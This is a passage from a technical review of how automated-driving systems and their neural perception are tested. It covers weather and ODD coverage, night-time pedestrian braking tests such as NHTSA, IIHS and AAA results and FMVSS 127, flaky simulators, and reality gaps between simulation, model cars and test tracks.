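*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) pairs each difficult scenario with a control scenario that checks whether normal driving has become worse. One of the three models in the study, AutoVLA, got safely past the point of conflict in 59.5% of the difficult scenarios. After further open-loop training the figure fell to 22.7%, and after two rounds of closed-loop training it rose to 78.5%. In the control scenarios, the share of runs without an incident fell from 98.2% at the start to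 96.3% at the end. Testing only the difficult scenarios would have missed this small decline.

*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, pairs familiar routes with versions that contain new types of situation. The drop in performance on the new versions measures how well a model handles unfamiliar situations, while a single score would mix this with its general driving ability. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) proposes describing driving models by failure-boundary profiles. In the parked-car scenario, the boundary would be the shortest distance at which the car still stops in time, which is 19 metres with prompt detection and 26 metres with late detection. Two cars with these boundaries would get the same score if every test placed the person 30 metres away.

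Search also works on models that combine vision and language. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) found considerably more failures with search than with random tests, though the models interpreted scenes inside the cabin and did not drive.

### Which part caused the failure?

A collision in a whole-system test does not show whether the DNN, the planner or something else was responsible. To find out, engineers can repeat the run with the DNN's output replaced by the simulator's own list of objects, which is always correct. If the car now stops, the collision depended on a perception error. If it still collides, the cause is the planner, the brakes or the scenario itself.

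Sometimes no single part is at fault. In the parked-car scenario, the car can stop in time only if the total delay is at most (20 − 12.1) / 13.9 ≈ 0.57 seconds. Suppose the DNN needs 0.3 seconds to detect the person, and the tracking software waits another 0.3 seconds to confirm the detection. Either delay alone would be harmless, but together they cause a collision at about 9 km/h. Either replacing the DNN's output or removing the wait would prevent this collision, so engineers who tried only the first would wrongly blame the DNN alone.

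Driving functions can interfere with each other. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) examines two versions of a system with four features: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking for other obstacles. When cruise control calls for acceleration while pedestrian protection calls for braking, an integration component selects which command reaches the car. If it selects the wrong one, the car can hit a pedestrian the system had detected in time.

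Their algorithm, FITEST, looks for such cases with a score that falls from 3 to 0. It calculates the score for each combination of a branch in the integration component and a safety requirement. The score stays above 2 until a test runs the branch, and above 1 until the component overrides the feature responsible for the requirement with a less safe command, such as weaker braking. It reaches 0 when the car also violates the requirement. The researchers then repeated the scenario with only the responsible feature active. If the violation disappeared, they attributed it to the interaction.

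After 12 hours, FITEST had found an average of 5.9 interaction failures in one version and 7.2 in the other. A search guided only by branch coverage and safety violations found 2.1 and 2.8, and one guided only by branch coverage found 0.4 and 1.8. All three searches covered every branch of the integration component, so full branch coverage was poor evidence that the component was safe. IEE's engineers reviewed four of the failures, none of which they had known about, and confirmed that interactions had caused them. *Automated repair of feature interaction failures* describes a follow-up technique, tried on two industrial systems, that locates and repairs the faulty lines of code.

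These methods need separate components, so developers of end-to-end models often have to infer causes from the pattern of failures. *SteerVLA* (2026) attributes some failures of a vision-language-action model to its single front camera, which cannot show an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. In others, the model changed lanes too early and then failed to recover, probably because its training data came mostly from expert drivers. Developers could check the first explanation by adding cameras, but checking the second would require retraining the model on examples of recovery.

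The pass criterion can also narrow down the cause of a failure before the test is run. For the emergency brake, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues counted a collision as critical only if the system had identified the pedestrian with more than 50% certainty, and their search favoured scenarios with high certainty. The search therefore targeted cases where the system detects a pedestrian but the car still hits them. Engineers would need a second search, favouring low certainty, to find pedestrians the DNN misses altogether.

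### Unrealistic and unavoidable failures

Search algorithms tend to move towards extreme values, and some of the failures they find could never happen. The parameter ranges for the emergency brake allowed a speed of 90 km/h (25 m/s) and bends with a radius of 40 metres or less. Following such a bend at that speed would require a sideways acceleration of at least 25² / 40 ≈ 15.6 m/s², well beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. Researchers call failures spurious when they do not come from a fault in the system, and *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) is partly about explaining them.

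Engineers can use constraints to exclude impossible combinations of scenario parameters. Ul Haq and colleagues, for example, limited the car to 20 km/h on steep, curved roads when they compared offline and online testing. But constraints that are too strict also remove rare situations that do occur. Engineers can also build scenarios from real incidents, as *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* does with historical records. The method could not reproduce the incidents completely because the system under test does not drive the way the original car did.

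Errors in the test equipment can make a car look safer or less safe than it is. In early results for the emergency brake, bends did not appear among the critical regions. The researchers traced this to an error in the TTC output, which had caused them to label some collisions as harmless. They noticed the error because the result contradicted what the engineers expected. This suggests that experts should review the regions where a car seems safe as well as those where it fails.

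Other failures are realistic, but no driver or system could prevent them once the person appears. For the parked-car scenario at 50 km/h on a dry road, simple arithmetic separates them from the rest, if an attentive driver takes one second to react:

| Distance at which the person comes into view | Who can stop in time |
|---|---|
| Less than 12 m | Nobody, because braking alone takes 12 m |
| 12–19 m | Only a system that reacts in less than 0.5 seconds |
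| 19–26 m | A system that reacts in 0.5 seconds, but not the driver |
| More than 26 m | Both |

A collision with a person who appears 22 metres ahead is a defect in a system that should react within half a second, even though a good driver would have hit the person too. At 10 metres, a collision provides no evidence about the DNN, but developers should still keep the case. A careful driver slows down when passing a row of parked cars, before anyone appears, and at 30 km/h the same system would stop in 8.5 metres. The scenario for an automated driving system should therefore begin early enough for the car to choose its own speed. An emergency brake does not control the approach speed, and IEE's engineers proposed other remedies for it, including a camera with a wider field of view and a message to drivers to slow down on bends in residential areas.

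## How are weather, light and road conditions covered?

The parked-car scenario specified speeds, distances and road grip, but no rain, fog or darkness. Engineers can add such conditions as parameters once they know which ones matter and how far each may vary. They get this information from the ODD, so its entries have to be precise enough to test.

### From "rain" to a measurable range

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out a common way to write an ODD, mainly for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. It arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy with three main branches. Scenery includes the type, geometry and surface of the road, junctions, and temporary structures. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates such as fog, and illumination. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the ego vehicle.

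Testers need a unit and limits for an entry such as "light rain" before they can test it. The values below are illustrative entries for a system that brakes for pedestrians. Lux is the unit for the amount of light falling on a surface.

| Attribute | Entry in the ODD | Four levels to test |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Up to 6 mm per hour | 0, 2, 4 and 6 mm per hour |
| Visibility in fog | At least 100 m | 100, 200, 500 and 2,000 m |
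| Light on the road | Unlit night to full daylight | 0.2, 10, 200 and 20,000 lux |
| Sun | Any position | Hidden, or 5°, 15° or 30° above the road ahead |
| Road surface | Allows braking of at least 5 m/s² | 5, 6, 7 and 8 m/s² |
| Pedestrian's clothing | Any | Black, white, reflective jacket, reflective strips |

Testers also need some runs beyond the limits, say at 10 mm of rain per hour, to see whether the car detects that it has left its ODD. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) use the example of automated trucks whose ODD includes motorways but excludes heavy snowfall. A truck caught in heavy snow has to detect it and bring itself to a low-risk state. Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the trucks fail to detect snowfall. If that happens too often, the developer may have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors.

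Even a measurable entry can miss conditions that affect a sensor. Spray from a lorry can blind a camera an hour after the rain has stopped, when a rain gauge would read zero.

### What each sensor loses

A camera records light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, and radar does much the same with radio waves. Bad conditions therefore affect the three sensors differently.

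| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the windscreen blur the image, and wet roads mirror headlights | Drops weaken real echoes and add false ones | Heavy rain weakens the signal, as does water on the sensor's cover |
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Droplets scatter the light on the way out and back | Little effect |
| Low sun | Glare hides dark outlines | Sunlight adds noise and can shorten the range | Little effect |
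| Darkness | Little light arrives from beyond the headlights' reach | Little effect | No effect |
| Dirt | Covers the same part of every image | Blocks part of the view | Dry dust matters little, but wet snow or ice can block the signal |

The effect of fog is easy to estimate. If *V* is the visibility, roughly the distance at which contrast drops to 5%, the share of contrast left at distance *d* is

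C(d) / C₀ = e^(−3d/V)

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a person 40 metres away keeps about 30% of their contrast in a daytime camera image. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo has only about 9% of its clear-air strength. Car radar usually has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, and passes through fog almost undisturbed. Raindrops are closer in size to that wavelength, so heavy rain affects radar more than fog does.

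At night, the light from headlights weakens with the square of the distance, so a person 40 metres away receives about a quarter of the light that reaches someone at 20 metres. Low beams also point downwards and may light only the person's legs.

Radar's resistance to fog and darkness is little help in a system like SMIRK, which brakes only if the camera's DNN confirms a person.

Because rain also lengthens the braking distance, the DNN has to find the pedestrian sooner, from a worse image.

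### Too many combinations

Six factors with four levels each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Simulating each combination once, at five minutes per run, would take about two weeks. A test track could not produce most of them on demand.

Pairwise testing, which Ul Haq and colleagues used for their steering networks, needs far fewer tests. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so there are 240 combinations to cover. Each test covers 15 of them, one for each pair of factors, so at least 240 / 15 = 16 tests are necessary. However, no set of 16 tests covers all 240, and in practice engineers need about 20. They also have to exclude impossible combinations, such as a low sun on a road with 0.2 lux.

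Such a set can easily miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as an unlit night, a slippery road and reflective strips. Those three factors have 64 combinations, so 20 tests can cover at most 31% of them. Covering every combination of three factors would take at least 64 tests. Even all 4,096 runs would leave out the values between the chosen levels and would not show how often cars meet each combination.

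A more basic problem is that the named conditions are categories people use, while a DNN responds to patterns of pixels. A person in black on an unlit road falls into the same cell of the test plan whether they stand in front of a dark hedge or a white van, but the contrast is far greater against the van. In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu collected the limitations listed in the owner's manuals of 11 cars from model year 2020. Besides rain, fog and glare, these limitations include umbrellas, luggage, wheelchairs, people in groups and clothes that blend into the background.

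Treating each of these conditions as a separate factor would again produce too many combinations to test, and the list would still be incomplete. Developers can also measure the images directly, for example the contrast between a person and the background, the person's height in pixels and the share of the body that is hidden. These measurements can reveal gaps that condition labels would miss, such as a test set with many "night" images but no low-contrast ones.

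### Where the bad weather comes from

Recorded images show real weather, but not much of it. Hsu reviewed the publications behind eight pedestrian datasets from 2010 to 2020. Three included rain and three included night, but none mentioned snow or fog, or recorded whether the headlights were on low or high beam. Newer datasets devoted to bad weather fill some of these gaps. Labelling remains difficult because fog that hides a pedestrian from the DNN may also hide them from the person drawing the bounding boxes.

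Researchers therefore began adding weather to clear images. *DeepTest* (2018) applied changes such as blur, fog and rain to recorded road images and checked whether steering networks still gave nearly the same angle:

|θ(changed image) − θ(original image)| ≤ ε

A metamorphic test checks how a network's outputs for two related inputs compare, so it needs no new labels. Here, the steering output should stay about the same when only the weather in the image changes. *DeepRoad* (2018) used generative networks to turn clear scenes into snowy or rainy ones, which looked more natural than images made with simple filters. A changed output is not always an error, though, because a careful driver would slow down in thick fog or on snow and might steer differently.

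A filter that spreads the same haze over the whole picture is also physically wrong, since fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If the distance *d* of each pixel is known, a better method mixes the original brightness *I* with the brightness of the fog *A*:

I_fog = I · e^(−3d/V) + A · (1 − e^(−3d/V))

Engineers can then set the visibility to 100 or 200 metres to match the ODD. The formula covers only the fog, not effects such as wet asphalt and the glow around headlights.

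Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, can produce such details. A developer can give one a daytime photograph and ask for the same street in heavy snow. But the model may also erase a distant pedestrian or invent one, which makes the original labels wrong. The prompt "heavy snow" also doesn't specify a snowfall rate in millimetres per hour, so it is hard to tell which part of the ODD the image represents. In video, the snow and the people must also stay consistent from frame to frame, or developers will mistake the effects of the generator's flicker for faults in the DNN.

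All these images are used only in offline tests, unless a simulator produces them while the car drives. A simulator can run the full loop and repeat a rain shower exactly, as long as its sensor models are right. Climate chambers expose real sensors to measured rain or fog, though usually over short distances and at low speeds. Test tracks add real tyres and brakes, but engineers have to wait for fog and get a low sun only briefly each day. A reasonable plan would use cheap synthetic images to look for weak points, then check the worst with real sensors.

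### Eleven cars by day and night

Hsu also analysed track tests from 2020 supervised by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Eleven cars from ten manufacturers drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road, standing in it or walking away. The weather was clear and the track had no street lighting. The measure was whether the car gave a collision warning, which indicates that it had detected the mannequin. The table combines the runs for all 11 cars and also shows four of the cars separately.

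| Car | Daylight | Night, low beam | Night, high beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 21 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 15 |
| 6 | 18 of 19 | 0 of 11 | 5 of 13 |
| 8 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 11 | 5 of 17 |
| 11 | 16 of 16 | 7 of 13 | 20 of 20 |
| All 11 | 174 of 190 (92%) | 102 of 152 (67%) | 159 of 191 (83%) |

Even when the results are split by light, the group average hides opposite weaknesses in two of the cars. In daylight, the cars as a group warned almost equally often for crossing pedestrians (92%) and those not crossing (91%). But car 4 missed the crossing mannequin in all six runs and detected the non-crossing one in all six, while car 7 warned in all 11 crossing runs and in only one of the five non-crossing runs.

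A count of warnings can also overstate a car's performance, because some warnings come too late. When the mannequin crossed from the near side, car 11 warned at an average time to collision (TTC) of 1.65 seconds in daylight, about 18 metres away. On low beam the average was 0.18 seconds, or 2 metres, far too late to stop. TTC values were higher for pedestrians who were not crossing, which more likely means that the warnings came earlier, though Hsu interprets it as slower detection.

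An overall score depends on the mix of test conditions. Car 8 warned in every daylight run and in no low-beam run, so its expected score equals the share of daylight runs. The table compares it with a hypothetical car that warns in 80% of runs in both conditions.

| Share of runs at night | Car 8 | Imaginary car |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 77% | 23% | 80% |

Someone who tests mostly by day would rank car 8 first. The last row uses the share of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 that happened at night, taken from the American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). That share counts deaths rather than encounters with pedestrians, and many streets are lit at night, so 23% does not predict how car 8 would do on the road. The table shows that no single weighting suits every purpose, and that readers who have the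 separate results can apply their own.

Reporting results separately makes each sample smaller. Car 8 gave no warnings in 11 runs on low beam, but if the runs were independent, its true warning rate could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence.

### Clothing and street lighting

Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, varied clothing and street lighting together for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group that insurers fund. Three 2023 models approached a crossing mannequin at 40 km/h. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2% of runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed on low beams, where 100% means the car stopped in time:

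| Car | Street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

More light helped the Mazda when the mannequin wore black, but not when it wore white. The Honda did better with white clothing at 10 lux than at 0 or 20, so testing only at those two levels would have missed its best result. The Mazda's 12 figures average 35%, although it never slowed for the mannequin with reflective strips.

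The strips, on the limbs and joints, help human drivers recognise a walking person. IIHS says the cause of the failures is unclear. One possible explanation is that a camera exposed for the bright strips records a few moving bars and almost no body, a pattern that may be rare in training data. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms too brittle. The Forester's results suggest that the task is within reach of current production cars, at least at 40 km/h.

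Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the systems work in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen.

AAA tested a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 versions of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. In 2019, earlier versions of these models hit the mannequin in every night run. The newer cars avoided it in 60% of night runs, with large differences between models. AAA then dressed the mannequin in the fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers of a US roadworker. During the day, the clothing did not worsen avoidance and sometimes improved it. At night, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

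AAA notes that the road was dry asphalt in all these runs. In a separate 2021 experiment, its engineers sprayed water over the windscreens of cars approaching a stopped vehicle, and the cars hit it in a third of the runs at 56 km/h. This method tests how water affects the camera's view, but not the longer braking distance on a wet road.

### The US darkness test

The US government adopted FMVSS 127, a performance standard for automatic emergency braking, in May 2024. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires cars to avoid hitting a pedestrian mannequin in daylight and in darkness. In the darkness tests, the road receives no more than 0.2 lux apart from the car's own lights, and the car must pass with low beams and again with high beams.

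The other test conditions are mild. The road is dry and has good grip, the temperature is between 0 and 40 °C, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain, snow or fog. Testers may not drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15° above the horizon and within 25° of the car's direction. The test therefore excludes a pedestrian in front of a low sun, a standard example of a SOTIF triggering condition. These exclusions make results repeatable, but passing the test doesn't show how the system performs in the excluded conditions.

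Daylight tests start at 2,000 lux, so light levels between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, including dusk and street-lit roads, are untested. The Honda's erratic results at 10 and 20 lux fall in this gap. The European consumer programme Euro NCAP partly complements the US rule, because most of its night tests use street lights and low beams, as Driving Vision News explains. Only one took place without street lighting, with the car's high beams on.

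FMVSS 127 also requires a car to warn the driver when dirt or another obstruction on a sensor degrades automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility also concerns whether a car can detect that its cameras' view is impaired.

The rule currently applies to most new cars from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the date to September 2031, open to comment for 60 days after its official publication. NHTSA's reason is that 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary, according to Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. Carmakers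 challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case was on hold in April 2026, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

Nearly all new light vehicles in the US already have automatic emergency braking under a voluntary commitment, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The dispute is therefore about how well it must work, especially in the dark. NHTSA is also asking for data on needless braking, since a carmaker could pass more of the night tests by lowering the DNN's confidence threshold. To check for needless braking, the standard requires the car to drive over a steel plate, of the kind that covers roadworks, without braking hard. This test uses only one plate on a dry track, so it covers few of the things a more sensitive detector might mistake for a person at night.

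## When can simulation results be trusted?

In the parked-car scenario, a car at 50 km/h had 20 metres to stop for a pedestrian and needed 19. With a margin this small, a minor error in the simulator can change the test result. If the DNN detects a real person one image later than a simulated one, the car travels another 1.4 metres and hits them. The car also hits them if the real brakes achieve 7 m/s² instead of the simulated 8. And if the detection time varies by one image between runs, the same test will sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

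Trust in a simulator depends on whether the DNN reacts to simulated sensor data as it does to real data, whether simulated cars and people move like real ones, and whether repeating a test gives the same result. These conditions are separate, so a simulator with photorealistic images can still model braking incorrectly.

### The same test, ten times

A test is flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others even though the test hasn't changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each test ten times in the open-source simulators CARLA and BeamNG. They generated 1,000 random tests for each combination of simulator and driving system, or 100 for the slowest, Transfuser. The table gives the requirement with the most flaky tests for each combination.

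| Simulator | Driving system | Requirement | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in controller | Keep away from fixed objects and the pavement | 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, with separate DNN components | Keep away from other vehicles | 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, an end-to-end DNN | Stay in lane | 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver | Keep away from other vehicles | 74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver on an empty single-lane road | Stay in lane | 1% |

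Discarding flaky tests would be a mistake. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 of them, and only one showed something physically impossible, a car hanging after the streets had disappeared. In the rest, the car either drove erratically or hit another vehicle in some runs and narrowly avoided it in others.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes such variation to physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and may finish in a different order. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky.

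Repeating a test makes it more likely to reveal an intermittent failure, but it can take many runs. If a test fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a test that fails 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten runs all pass, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. In Amini and colleagues' experiments, a random search that ran each Pylot test once found 19 violations of the distance requirement, while one that ran each test ten times found 66. At 5.6 minutes a run, repeating 1,000 tests ten times would take one computer 39 days. The team also trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, so that testers could repeat only the tests flagged as flaky.

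Flakiness also makes it harder to judge whether a change has worked. If a test fails before engineers retrain a DNN and passes afterwards, the difference may be due to chance, so they need to run the test repeatedly before and after retraining and compare the share of failed runs.

### The same test in two simulators

A simulator can also produce the same wrong result every time. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem et al., 2020) compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, using a system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. In each simulator, an evolutionary search produced 400 scenarios in which the pedestrian came within a metre of the car or the time to collision fell to half a second or less. The researchers counted a safety violation if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian.

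The totals were almost equal, at 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. The researchers then replayed each simulator's scenarios in the other:

| Original result | Result of the replay | PreScan scenarios in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Violation | 78 | 212 |
| Violation | Close encounter, but pedestrian detected | 45 | 0 |
| Violation | No close encounter | 106 | 24 |
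| No violation | Violation | 38 | 0 |
| No violation | No violation | 133 | 164 |

The verdict stayed the same for 94% of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios but only 53% of the PreScan ones. Most of the PreScan violations that disappeared did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close, which points to differences in simulated motion. In 45 cases they still came close but the system detected the pedestrian, so the simulated sensor data probably differed too.

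The team used a bare, straight road to keep the two versions alike, but the PreScan pedestrian was a man and the Pro-SiVIC pedestrian was a woman in different clothes who pumped her arms like a sprinter. In PreScan, violations occurred mainly when the car travelled faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, they depended mostly on the pedestrian's direction and speed, so engineers would have investigated different weaknesses depending on which simulator they had. In both simulators, every scenario at 72 km/h or more was a violation. That shared result is the most credible, but the study didn't include a real car, so it can't show which simulator was right where they differed.

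### From a simulator to a model car

Model cars make it affordable to compare simulation with reality. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used the same kind of model car and simulated twin as in their later comparison of offline and online testing. Three lane-keeping networks drove single laps with distorted camera images. Across 285 pairs of physical and simulated runs, the outcomes were equally severe in 58%, worse on the physical track in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

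For a safety argument, the most important figure is the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. In 25 (29%) of the 86 distorted-image tests that the networks passed in simulation, the physical car left the track at least briefly. The networks' uncertainty in simulation helped predict these failures. It was measured by how much the steering angle varied when random parts of the network were switched off. Physical runs of only the 42 tests with the highest uncertainty would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures.

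Stocco and colleagues found that the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the track, but the distributions of the car's position in the lane differed. Comparing only the DNNs' outputs would therefore have overstated the simulator's fidelity. However, they trained separate versions of each network for the simulator and the track, so their results don't isolate how one DNN reacts to images from both.

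Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, came closer to doing so. They ran the same software in four settings, two of which mixed real and simulated parts. One driving system had separate components and found obstacles by grouping lidar points. The other was an end-to-end DNN with a camera. On a course with obstacles on and just after bends, they failed this often:

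| Setting | Sensor data | Motion | System with separate components | End-to-end DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated | 0 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated | Real | 2 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed reality | Real, with simulated objects added | Real | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Physical test | Real | Real | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 |

The simulator produced too few failures for one system and too many for the other. Using real motion alone did little to correct this, but using real sensor data brought the failure counts close to those in the physical tests. When the researchers gave the first system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the physical course, so perception errors had caused its failures.

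Simulated motion was inaccurate too. For the same steering commands, the simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small on left turns and 14% too small on right turns. The team suspects the simulator's makers had calibrated it on right turns.

These samples are small and come from a slow model car. The end-to-end DNN had also trained only on real images, so every simulated image was somewhat out of distribution. A network trained on both real and simulated images might transfer better.

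### From a simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a full-size car running the open-source driving software Apollo. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They simulated 1,294 versions in a digital copy of a Californian test track, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of versions. They then ran seven versions on the real track with a moving dummy as the pedestrian.

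| Result in simulation | Versions | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Narrowly safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

This is good evidence that simulation helps engineers choose track tests. About 25 runs took eight people a full day. If only 2% of versions are unsafe, random selection would probably have found one unsafe run at most. In one of the five unsafe runs, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it.

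The evidence that a car that passes in simulation is safe is much weaker. In one version, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,270 versions that passed in simulation were unsafe on the track, simulation would have missed about 85 unsafe versions and found only about 26. The true number missed is probably lower, because the team chose some versions close to known failures, but five versions are too few to tell.

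The track results also varied. In five runs of one version, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because a person had to trigger the dummy by hand. To remove that source of error, Fremont and colleagues measured the dummy's movements in four runs and used those measurements to simulate each run five times. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest deviation between two paths in position or time. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, and from one another by 1 to 4.

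The simulator was deterministic, so the variation between simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Similar variation could occur in a real car. Engineers who fix the timing of every computation to make tests repeatable may therefore hide a real weakness.

### Comparing simulators with each other and with the road

One response is to use several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined the results of two simulators, giving priority to failures they agreed on. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin, a simulation built to copy a particular vehicle, better than either simulator alone. But the digital twin is itself a simulator, so this is only indirect evidence about real cars. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) adds that tests on which simulators agree should also be less flaky.

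Agreement between simulators is more useful for deciding which failures to investigate first than for declaring a car safe. In Borg and colleagues' data, requiring agreement would have cut the PreScan violations from 229 to 78. Some of the other 151 may have been real weaknesses that Pro-SiVIC failed to reproduce, so a developer should test a sample of them on a track. If both simulators leave out the spray from lorries, both will wrongly show that a car copes well with a wet motorway.

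Engineers can instead validate a simulator statistically against real drives. A loose method compares overall distributions, such as how often the car brakes hard. Suppose a real car stops 5 metres from a pedestrian in one scenario and 1 metre away in another, and the simulator gives these distances the other way round. The distributions are identical even though both simulated results are wrong. Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, therefore argues for comparing each real scenario with a simulation of the same scenario.

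Waabi reports an average realism score of 99.7% for its own simulator. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Tech Brew (2025) that the industry had no universal framework for assessing realism, and the company called on others to publish their scores. As with detection accuracy, an average can hide poor results in near misses or low sun, so developers need separate scores for those conditions.

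Mixed reality testing can also be used for large vehicles. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes driving a real truck on a track while simulated road users are added to the live camera and lidar data its software receives. The truck's motion and the background are real, but an added pedestrian is simulated. The method therefore provides better evidence about braking than about whether the DNN would detect a real person.

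### Recorded drives and generated worlds

Engineers can also build simulations from recordings. For example, 3D Gaussian splatting represents a recorded street as many small coloured blobs and renders new views from them. Waymo (2026) points out that the images break down when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because the recording lacks the necessary views. The images therefore become less reliable just when a car starts to fail and leaves the recorded route.

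Learned world models avoid this limit by generating new sensor data as the car drives. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Genie 3 and produces camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or other road users, partly through written prompts. They can also create events that no car in the fleet has recorded, such as meeting an elephant, and convert ordinary dashcam video into the sensor data a Waymo car would have received.

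The makers have published little about accuracy. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo gave no benchmark results or independent evaluations. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the British company Wayve says that early tests with its GAIA-3 model closely mirror real driving results and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen fivefold. The lower rejection rate presumably means that more of the generated scenes are usable, but it does not measure how well they predict failures on the road.

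Using one learned model to test another introduces a new kind of error, because both may have the same blind spots. *GAIA-2* (2025), which describes an earlier Wayve model, explains that the generator can take embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a scene) from a proprietary driving model as input. If those embeddings barely distinguish a dark figure in front of the sun from an empty road, the generator may draw an empty road, and the test won't check whether the driving model detects the person. Training both models on recordings from the same fleet could have a similar effect. If a DNN misses 4% of real pedestrians, but the generator draws half of those missed pedestrians more clearly than they would appear in reality, the test may show a miss rate of only 2%.

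A conventional simulator places a pedestrian at known coordinates and calculates whether the car hits them. A world model can lose or alter people, as diffusion models can when they add snow to a photograph, so another learned model may have to judge whether a collision occurred. Driving data also contain few crashes, so a world model has few examples of what happens after a bad decision.

Developers can check for shared blind spots by regenerating real drives in which the DNN failed and seeing whether the network still fails. Keeping those drives out of both models' training data would make the check stronger.

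### What ISO/PAS 34506 qualifies

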